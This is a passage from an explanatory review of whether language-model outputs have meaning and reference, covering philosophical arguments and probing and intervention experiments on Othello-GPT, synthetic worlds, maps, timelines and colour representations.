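Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs have no meaning. In their view, words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and language models cannot have these intentions.

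In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say her sentence is false, because she meant the animal. A speaker's intentions can also determine who "she" is in a story about two women, or whether "tall" means tall for an adult or for a five-year-old. Even a word with only one meaning in English could mean something else in another possible language, so they argue that an intention is needed to settle which language someone is speaking.

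Such intentions do not have to be conscious. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and she intends to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal causes her words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have nothing like this, because tokenizers divide text by how often strings occur, not by what they mean. "Bat" gets the same number in every text, so the model represents it by the same vector whatever the writer meant. On their view, training then teaches the model which tokens tend to occur together but nothing about bats.

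The claim about vectors is true only at the network's input. Attention layers then add information from earlier in the text, so "bat" leads to different activations after "cricket" than after "vampire". Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT, a 2018 language model, in which an ambiguous word's vectors clustered by sense. If a model has a state for one sense of "bat" and that state causes the model's words, it is at least a candidate for an intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it. Their account would then make an internal mapping necessary for meaning, and experiments could provide evidence for or against their conclusion.

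Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations, but the same argument applies to the concepts in Sita's head. They assume that her concepts are about bats, and without an account of what makes them so, it is hard to show that a model's vectors could not be about bats in the same way.

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require some intention as well as a history of use. Kripke himself held that someone who picks up a name has to intend to use it as others do, so a person who hears the name Napoleon and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think an intention of this kind would be undemanding, and they leave open whether models have it.

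The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain reference without intentions. They hold that a name refers to the main source of the information that a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model's "Muhammad" might then always refer to a famous boxer, even in an output that gives another Muhammad his credit score. This objection also depends on the name having the same vector in every context.

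If the outputs mean nothing, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply the meaning. When a chatbot says that a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers take "bat" to mean the animal because they treat the sentence as if a competent speaker had written it. They could do the same with an ant's trail that looked like a sentence, but ants' trails almost never answer people's questions, while chatbots often answer them correctly. Readers' interpretation cannot explain this difference. An internal mapping could help explain it, whether or not the outputs count as meaningful.

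### Reference without understanding

Several philosophers and linguists who argue that models' words may refer do not think reference would settle whether models understand anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière make no claim about understanding and warn against inferring knowledge or consciousness from reference. Neurons, for example, can represent edges without understanding what an edge is. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

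On Lederman and Mahowald's account, even a photocopier produces words that refer. They argue that models may have beliefs but are open to the possibility that models lack semantic understanding. In their view, rabbits and spiders have beliefs, so having beliefs does not require great intelligence.

Søgaard says that models have semantic understanding, but defines it as the ability to comprehend, and perhaps produce, texts in their linguistic context. A model could have this ability without being conscious or knowing what a coconut looks like.

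## Experiments on small worlds whose true state is known

It is easier to determine whether a network has an internal mapping than whether that mapping amounts to reference, especially when researchers know every fact the text depends on. They rarely do for ordinary text. Nobody has a complete record of where the characters in a novel keep their belongings, and a model may have trained on a plot summary that states the answer. In a synthetic world, such as a board game or a simulated street grid, a program can compute the true state after every token. Researchers can check the network against that state at each step, and can also make sure that the training text never describes it directly.

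Many of these experiments have two parts. The first trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict some property of the world, such as the contents of one square, from the network's activations. If the probe is accurate on new texts, the activations contain information about that property. But the network might not use the information, or the activations might hold only a record of the text, from which the probe has learned to work out the state. The second part is a causal intervention, in which researchers keep the text the same, change the activations to represent a different state, and check whether the output fits the new state.

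### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are occupied at the start. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc can change colour several times in one game. To tell whether a move is legal, a player has to know the current colours of the discs along the lines through the chosen square.

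In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each move was given only as the name of a square, such as "F4", and each of the 60 playable squares had its own token. The training data contained no explicit information that there was a board, that C4 is next to C5 or that discs have colours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

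The researchers then checked whether the network's most probable next move was legal in games it had not trained on. The version trained on random games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, and the championship version 5.17%. An untrained network did so 93% of the time. To test whether memorised games could explain this, they trained another network on 20 million games without the opening move C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was 0.02%.

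They next trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which uses weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. On an untrained network, the flexible probe misclassified about a quarter of squares, so traces of the moves that any network would preserve could not alone explain its accuracy on the trained one.

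For the intervention, the researchers adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for one chosen disc switched to the opposite colour. They had to repeat this at several layers because later layers otherwise drew on unedited information. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the changed board. If there were ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten and counted both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Judged against the changed board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

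The edit also worked on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, where it cut the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is hard to explain by correlations between moves, because no game in the training data could have led to these boards. The network had apparently learned something about which moves a board allows, separately from how the board came about.

### Mine and yours

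Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because the network represents a disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, not as black or white. The failure had seemed to mean that the network stored the board in a complicated form, but when they trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

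The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then s × t, where +1 means black. No weighted sum of s and t equals this product in all four cases, so a linear probe can fail to find the colour even when the activations contain both numbers. A probe with a hidden layer can learn the multiplication. Coding discs as "mine" and "yours" also suits the game, since the rules are the same for both players.

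The discovery made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding a single vector, the direction for "mine", to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty". They found another direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, and editing it changed the predicted moves too.

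Researchers have since repeated and extended the experiment. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear representation of the board appears even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and becomes clearer in deeper networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested the idea with new probing methods on a range of language models. Othello-GPT was trained on a game with one set of rules, whereas ordinary text describes many worlds. *MetaOthello* (2026) comes somewhat closer to ordinary text by training each network on a mixture of games.

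### Beakers and treasure chests

Li, Nye and Andreas had tried probes and interventions on models that process English a year before Othello-GPT, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). They took BART and T5, already trained on large collections of general text, and trained them further on two kinds of small world. In Alchemy, a text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives human-written instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. If the player takes a key that was the only thing in a chest, the chest is now empty, even though the text doesn't include that fact.

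Linear probes recovered much of this information. The table gives results for T5, an untrained network, and a rule that assumes nothing has changed since the start. An object counts as correct only if the probe is right about every fact tested for it, and a state counts as correct only if every object in it is correct.

| | Alchemy, objects correct | Alchemy, states correct | TextWorld, objects correct | TextWorld, states correct |
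|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The advantage for single beakers was modest, and the probe seldom got a whole set of beakers right. Most of the advantage seems to come from the earlier training on general text. In TextWorld, the probe recovered 38.9% of complete states from a T5 that had not been trained on the games, compared with 14.4% from the best network trained only on the games.

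The information about a beaker was mostly in the activations at the words that first described it. BART and T5 can store it there because the activations in their encoders, unlike those in GPT, depend on later words as well as earlier ones. An instruction to drain the second beaker can therefore change the activations at the words "the second beaker" several sentences earlier.

Li, Nye and Andreas used this for their intervention. They wrote two texts that began with the same beakers. In the first text the first beaker was emptied, and in the second text the second was. They then replaced the first text's activations at the second beaker's description with those from the second text. The result should have represented a situation that neither text described, in which both beakers were empty. After the swap, 75% of the instructions that T5 generated made sense if both were empty, compared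 with 38% and 29% for the two original texts. For BART the figure was 58%, compared with 20% and 16%.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) also used Alchemy, but judged models by their predictions instead of by probes, and reports results that conflict with those of Li, Nye and Andreas. Giving a model explicit descriptions of the state during training improved both its knowledge of the state and its prediction of text, so ordinary training had left a useful part of the state unlearned. Both findings can be right, because a probe may find information that a model barely uses.

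### Karel and the control for what a probe learns

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, addressed the concern that a probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. They generated 500,000 programs of six to ten commands in Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. Their version had five commands, which move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each training text contained five starting grids, the five grids the program produced from them, and then the program itself.

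The network had to predict the program from the grids, and by the end of training it wrote a correct one for 92.4% of new problems. The test differed from the one Bender and Koller had proposed, which used only source code, because the pairs of grids worked rather like assertions. But the training text never included the grids between the first command and the last. Jin and Rinard trained probes to find the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command the network wrote.

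A flexible enough probe could find the robot even if the activations held only a list of the commands so far, because the probe could learn to follow the commands itself. To test for this, Jin and Rinard kept the same programs and activations but recomputed the robot's positions under different rules. In one version, the commands for left and right swapped meanings. In the other, all five commands changed, so that "turnRight", for example, moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes on the new positions. If the network had stored only a list, probes should learn the original rules and the changed ones about equally well.

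| Rules for the robot | Linear probe | 1-layer network as probe | 2-layer network as probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rules | 63.2 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| Left and right swapped | 57.3 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| All commands changed | 53.1 | 66.7 | 76.1 |

The scores combine the accuracy for the three properties. Every probe did best with the real rules, which counts against the idea that the network stored only a list. But the most flexible probe still scored 76.1 with rules that played no part in the network's training, so most of its 82.3 is weak evidence of what the network represents. The difference between the rows is better evidence than any single score. It is small when only left and right are swapped, as expected, because the robot's mirrored path is easy to work out from the real one.

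As further evidence, the probes' scores rose during the last quarter of training along with the proportion of correct programs, which went from 25% to over 90%. Jin and Rinard also suggest that the network represents where the robot will be after commands the network hasn't written yet, but the evidence for this is weak. Their best probe did worse than assuming that nothing would change when predicting one command ahead, and only slightly better when predicting two ahead (77.3 against 75.6). They also did not edit the activations, so their experiment does not show that the network uses what the probes found.

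### Uncertainty about the state

A list of Othello moves determines the board completely, but most texts leave the situation they describe partly uncertain. The formula for the next word represents this uncertainty as the probability of each world state given the text so far. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call this set of probabilities a belief state and look for it inside small transformers.

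One of their examples is a process that repeatedly writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point should give each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it came from either the second step, which always writes a 1, or the random step, which writes a 1 half the time. The second step is therefore twice as likely, so the process is now about to write a random digit with probability 2/3 and a 0 with probability 1/3. If the next digit is also 1, it must have been the random one, and the observer knows exactly where the process is.

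In general, if η is the list of probabilities before a token x, the list afterwards is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

T(x) is a table with the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other state while producing x. The denominator adds up the results, so the new probabilities sum to one.

Two belief states can differ and still give the same prediction for the next token. At the start, the observer expects 0 or 1 with equal probability. After "01", the next digit is random, so the observer makes the same prediction, but now knows that the digit after that will be 0. A network that kept only its next prediction would lose this information and do worse one step later.

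Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state is the set of probabilities for the three hidden states, given the tokens so far. Each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the final layer's 64 numbers to the three probabilities, and the mapped points closely matched the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which text and fitted the map again, the pattern disappeared.

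A second process generated two random bits and then a third that depended on whether the first two differed. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The network also represented these states differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers.

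These processes have three to five hidden states, and the researchers did not test whether the networks carry out the updating formula. A recurrent network carries everything forward in a single running state, so to predict as well as possible it must keep all the information about the past that bears on the future. This is a theorem, but it does not apply directly to transformers, because they can look back at earlier tokens. Training produced a linear representation of the belief states in these experiments, but someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without one.

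### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

So far, experiments on small worlds have mostly supported the idea that prediction leads to an internal model of the state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that the usual tests are too easy. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of the names of the start and destination, followed by a list of compass directions. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after randomly changing the length of each street to roughly imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

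All three did very well on the older tests. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could usually identify the intersection the route had reached. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues then added two tests. For compression, they gave the network two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether it allowed the same continuations after both. The pair scored zero if the network allowed even one continuation after only one of the routes. For distinction, they gave it two routes that led to different situations. They took the continuations that were legal in only one of the situations and scored the network by the proportion it also allowed in only that situation.

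| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with changed street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The compression test is strict because it counts a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%. A network can therefore fail by giving a nonexistent street a probability of 2% after one route and zero after the other. The researchers also tried other thresholds and rules.

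To show the problem, they drew a map from routes that the random-walk network produced. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The map had streets that ran east but were labelled northwest, and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional slips do not explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate came out much closer to the real one. The drawn map shows the network's inconsistencies, but the network itself may contain no map of any kind.

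The researchers tested how much this matters in practice by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one and letting it continue. With no turns replaced, the network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99% of the time. This fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns at random, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk network still produced a valid route 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns.

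A probe could identify the right intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time, yet the network often could not recover from a single wrong turn. The probe alone could not have revealed that the network either did not use this position or had not learned which streets led out of it.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other researchers trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, which it did almost perfectly. In Newtonian mechanics, the planets' future motion depends on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, but the network showed little tendency to rely on these quantities when it had to extrapolate. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation.

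A network might predict orbits without finding gravity, as Johannes Kepler did in the early seventeenth century. He described the planets' orbits as ellipses and gave a rule for how a planet's speed changes along its path, which is enough to predict where the planet will be without referring to force. Newton's laws explain the ellipses and also apply to falling apples, but a network trained only on orbits would not lower its loss by being able to predict how apples fall.

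*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persisted in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens, and that the reason is unclear. The paper investigates whether the assumptions built into a transformer are responsible. If they are, the failure is evidence about this kind of network more than about prediction in general.

### When prediction requires the state

Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove that, in a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, a network that allows exactly the legal tokens at every point also allows exactly the legal sequences. Such a network allows the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state. If two states have different legal futures, it allows at least one continuation from one state that it rules out from the other. This holds only if the network is exactly right, and one that is nearly always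 right may not track the state at all.

Their example is a version of the game Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 doesn't count discs at all. Yet if the columns hold 1,000 discs each, its moves are legal in more than 99% of states, so counting could raise that figure by less than one percentage point.

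In Othello, by contrast, a single disc often affects which moves are legal on the next turn, so in the editing experiments, changing one disc without editing the activations left an average of more than two and a half errors in the predicted moves. A network that loses track of the board soon has a higher loss. This may be why Othello-GPT is the clearest success among these experiments.

The training data matter as well as the rules. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two original versions of Othello-GPT, the one trained on random games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly. The random version also kept playing almost perfectly after the researchers replaced some of its moves, while the championship version failed immediately. Experts avoid most legal moves, so a network trained on their games can predict well without learning what happens after an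 unusual move.

The championship version had also trained on far fewer games, which could explain the difference on its own. The taxi experiment partly tests this explanation. The routes with changed street lengths contained about 14 times as many tokens as the shortest routes, yet the network trained on them was hardly better at distinction and slightly worse at compression. Training on random walks did help, but they were also the largest of the three sets, so the amount of data may still have played some part.

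A model can also solve simple problems without tracking their state consistently. Vafa and colleagues gave several chatbots puzzles about seating three people in three seats, which allows only six arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible. Its score on this test, called compression, was 21%.

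Even a network that tracks the state may not always need it. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the 30th move of a game, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then few squares are empty, and a growing share of those are legal moves, so a rough rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to use both the rough rule and the board.

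## Representations of real places, times and colours in models trained on text

Researchers rarely know every fact behind an ordinary text, but some are on record, such as where a city is, when a person died and how similar two colours look. Researchers can therefore probe a large language model for these facts and compare the results with a gazetteer, a list of dates or measurements of human vision.

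### A map and a timeline

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 models one name at a time, such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra", and saved the residual stream activations at the last token of the name. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places, the years historical figures died, and the dates of songs, films, books and newspaper headlines.

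The table gives R² scores for names that the probes had not trained on. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

| Names | Number | Smallest model (7B), linear probe | Largest model (70B), linear probe | Largest model, probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
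| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe hardly improved its scores, so the information seems to be in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Scores rose through the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that the model computes a place's rough location whenever the name appears. However, putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably.

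The map is rougher than an R² of 0.911 suggests. The probe's typical error is about 30% of the error from always guessing the average location. On a world map that is hundreds of kilometres, far more than the width of the Channel at Calais. The low scores for New York suggest that the models encode much less about where things are within a city, though many of the places on that list are obscure.

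### What the probe contributes

As in the Karel experiment, some of what a probe appears to find may be its own work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for probes that label the words in a text, for example as nouns or verbs. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is then

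selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, one probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control task, and another scores 96% and 70%. The second probe is better evidence about the network because it is much worse at memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy. Selectivity is still a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends treating an accurate probe with low selectivity as inconclusive.

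*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of a real language task.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count the bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels when both already have the language model's activations. In one method, the prequential code, they train the probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next ones. If the activations contain the property in a simple form, the probe soon predicts the labels well, and the remaining ones take few bits. If the labels are random, each new one takes as many bits as it would without the probe. Two probes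 can reach the same final accuracy but need very different numbers of bits. Voita and Titov argue that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't depend on carefully adjusting the probe's size and training.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on names the probes had not been trained on, so memorising names could not have helped, but the probes could have memorised where countries are. If the model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could learn France's location from its training examples and put every French town in the middle of France. The resulting map would look good even though the model did not represent where any country or town is.

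Gurnee and Tegmark removed all the places in one country from the probe's training data, then used the probe to predict their locations. For each place, they measured the error as the proportion of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error was 0.071 normally and 0.164 for places in a country removed from training. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this only weak evidence for a map, since the model might represent larger regions that include several countries.

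### Colours without sight

Models can learn about places from text such as atlases, but colour seems harder to learn this way. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared colour words in BERT and two similar models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. Their data came from 51 people who had each named 330 coloured chips. They got a vector for each colour word by averaging the model's activations over 366 simple sentences that followed a few fixed forms, such as "the skirt is red".

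They measured structural similarity in two ways. The first, representational similarity analysis, never matches a vector with a colour directly. It works as follows:

1. Take the 18 most common colour words, which form 153 pairs.
2. For each pair, calculate how similar the two words' vectors are.
3. For the same pair, calculate how similar the two colours are in CIELAB.
4. Check whether the two lists rank the pairs in a similar order.

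Colour similarities in BERT's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.24 with those in human vision. For two pairs of colours picked at random, both rank the same pair as more alike about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Smaller versions of BERT did worse.

The second method fitted a linear map from word vectors to CIELAB and scored much higher, with a selectivity of 0.76 for BERT. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each chip's vector was a mixture of word vectors, weighted by how often people used each word for the chip. If half of them called it blue and half green, its vector was halfway between the two. These proportions come from people who can see, and a linear map could recover them even if the 18 word vectors were random. Unsurprisingly, vectors of simple word counts scored 0.70 to 0.72 on this test. In the first test, which avoids the problem, the best word-count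 method had a correlation of 0.17.

Abdou and colleagues also found that colour words matched human vision less well if they often occurred in fixed expressions, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", and better if they described many different things. How often a word occurred in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference. The models therefore seem to have learned about colour mostly in ways other than from such statements, which are close to the assertions that Merrill and colleagues gave their ideal learner.

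### Learning a compass from two directions

If a model has learned how colours or directions relate to one another, a few examples might be enough to connect all of them to something outside the model. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They represented a direction as a grid of zeros with a single 1, so a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". The prompt contained examples from one part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the model had to name directions from another part, such as southwest. They represented a colour by the three numbers computers use to specify it. The prompt gave the names of 63 colours, most of them similar to one another, and the test used other colours.

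GPT-3 could have memorised such grids and colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated each world. In a rotated grid, "north" might mean right and "east" down, and they rotated the colours in the same way. In a third version, they assigned the words at random, which destroyed the relations between them.

| GPT-3, first answer correct | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
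| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

Most answers were wrong, even though the scoring was generous enough to count "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". Guessing among the eight compass directions would be right 13% of the time. But GPT-3 did equally well in the original and rotated worlds, and much worse in the random one, so it was evidently using the relations between the words. The GPT-2 models, which are at least a hundred times smaller, did little better than chance.

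The rotated worlds show how much of Putnam's relabelling problem structure can solve. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign eight names to eight directions, but only 16 preserve the angles between the directions. These are the eight rotations, each with or without a mirror image. Structure therefore rules out nearly all the alternatives but doesn't determine which of the 16 is correct. An example of north narrows them to two, and adding an example of east leaves one. These examples have to come from outside the structure. In this experiment they were also text, so they connected "north" to a position in rows of digits rather than to a direction in the physical world.

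### Maps from word counts

The main argument for reading less into these results is that very simple methods can produce a map of this kind. Towns that are close together tend to appear in the same texts, so counting how often their names occur together gives an estimate of which towns are neighbours. As Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that such counts yield approximate relative positions of cities. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) also describes evidence that models built from word co-occurrence recover some properties of geographical maps. Louwerse and a colleague found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

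The earlier studies of real cities covered only a few hundred well-known ones and found fairly weak correlations. Gurnee and Tegmark used nearly 40,000 places but did not report how well word counts would do on the same list, so it is unclear how much of their R² such counts could explain.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out mathematically why word counts lead to maps. Their theory is about word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a single vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The relevant quantity is pointwise mutual information:

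PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

The measure of co-occurrence is zero if words i and j appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they appear together more often. Training gives the words vectors whose products approximate these values.

Now suppose that many words are seasonal. "Ski" is more common in texts about winter and "beach" in texts about summer. If t is the time of year that a text is about, and word i is most common around time tᵢ, then

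P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends on g. The PMI of two words therefore depends only on how far apart their seasons are. In a table with this property, the main patterns are waves, and the strongest wave usually has a period of one year. It contributes two numbers to each month's vector, cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12) for month m, and these put the twelve months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples.

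Historical years work similarly but form an open curve, since the last year does not lead back to the first. Places have waves in two dimensions. The slowest waves change gradually from one end of the map to the other, so a weighted sum of a few of them approximates a coordinate. This is why a linear probe can find latitude and longitude. The predicted shapes matched those in both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry.

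Karkada and colleagues then took a table of how often 25,000 words occur together and deleted the count for every pair of months. They left out May, which is also a common verb. The months still formed a circle in the right order in the vectors trained on this table, because other seasonal words supplied the missing information. This was possible because the vectors had to be compact, with 1,000 numbers per word, or 25 million in total, for a table with about 312 million different entries. Training therefore keeps patterns that affect many words and loses details that affect only a few.

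This explanation of how a model could learn a map doesn't show that the map is an illusion. The counts have this structure because ski resorts open in winter and people write about it. The variable t is a fact about the world that affects thousands of words, and compressing the counts recovers it. Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted a collection of correlations with a model of what produced them, but here compressing enough correlations leads to a simple model.

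The theory implies that a map in a network's activations is no evidence that the network does anything more sophisticated than a word embedding. Such a map is also no evidence that it represents a real place, as Middle-earth shows. But the theory does not explain everything in a large model. An embedding has only one vector for "May", whereas in a language model the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

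### Comparison with systems that see

If co-occurrence produces these structures, a model trained on pictures might develop some of them too, because things mentioned together in text often appear together in photographs. One way to test this is to join a trained language model and a trained image model with a simple connection and see whether the combination works.

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Jack Merullo and colleagues connected an image encoder to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, through a single linear layer. They trained only this layer, using images with captions. GPT-J could then caption images and answer questions about them fairly well. Because the layer has millions of parameters and learned from matched pairs, this result shows that a simple translation between the two models' representations exists, but not that those representations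 had the same structure.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a much broader claim, that models of all kinds are converging on one representation of reality. Their theoretical argument also relies on PMI. In a world of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one sentence, two pictures would occur close together as often as the corresponding sentences, so both pairs would have the same PMI. Models whose vectors reproduce PMI would therefore learn the same similarities from pictures as from text. Real pictures and sentences do not correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can convey what a total solar eclipse is like, and how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

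To measure convergence between vision and language models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model, and for its caption, the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the average proportion of items on both lists. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was 0.16, or 1.6 items out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement.

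*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the match between vision and language models is weak. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car, so any two sensible models will agree. In a large collection, a vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model might pick a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but two vision models, or two language models, kept agreeing with each other as the collection grew. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange items differently within them. Such a match could rule out a relabelling that swaps cars with cathedrals, but not one that swaps two similar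 cars.

Researchers also disagree about the trend. Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it continues if the captions are clean and informative, though agreement between text and images remains well below agreement within text or within images. Size may matter less than the kind of text and training. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), a 109-million-parameter model trained on text that accompanied web images scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model several hundred times larger.

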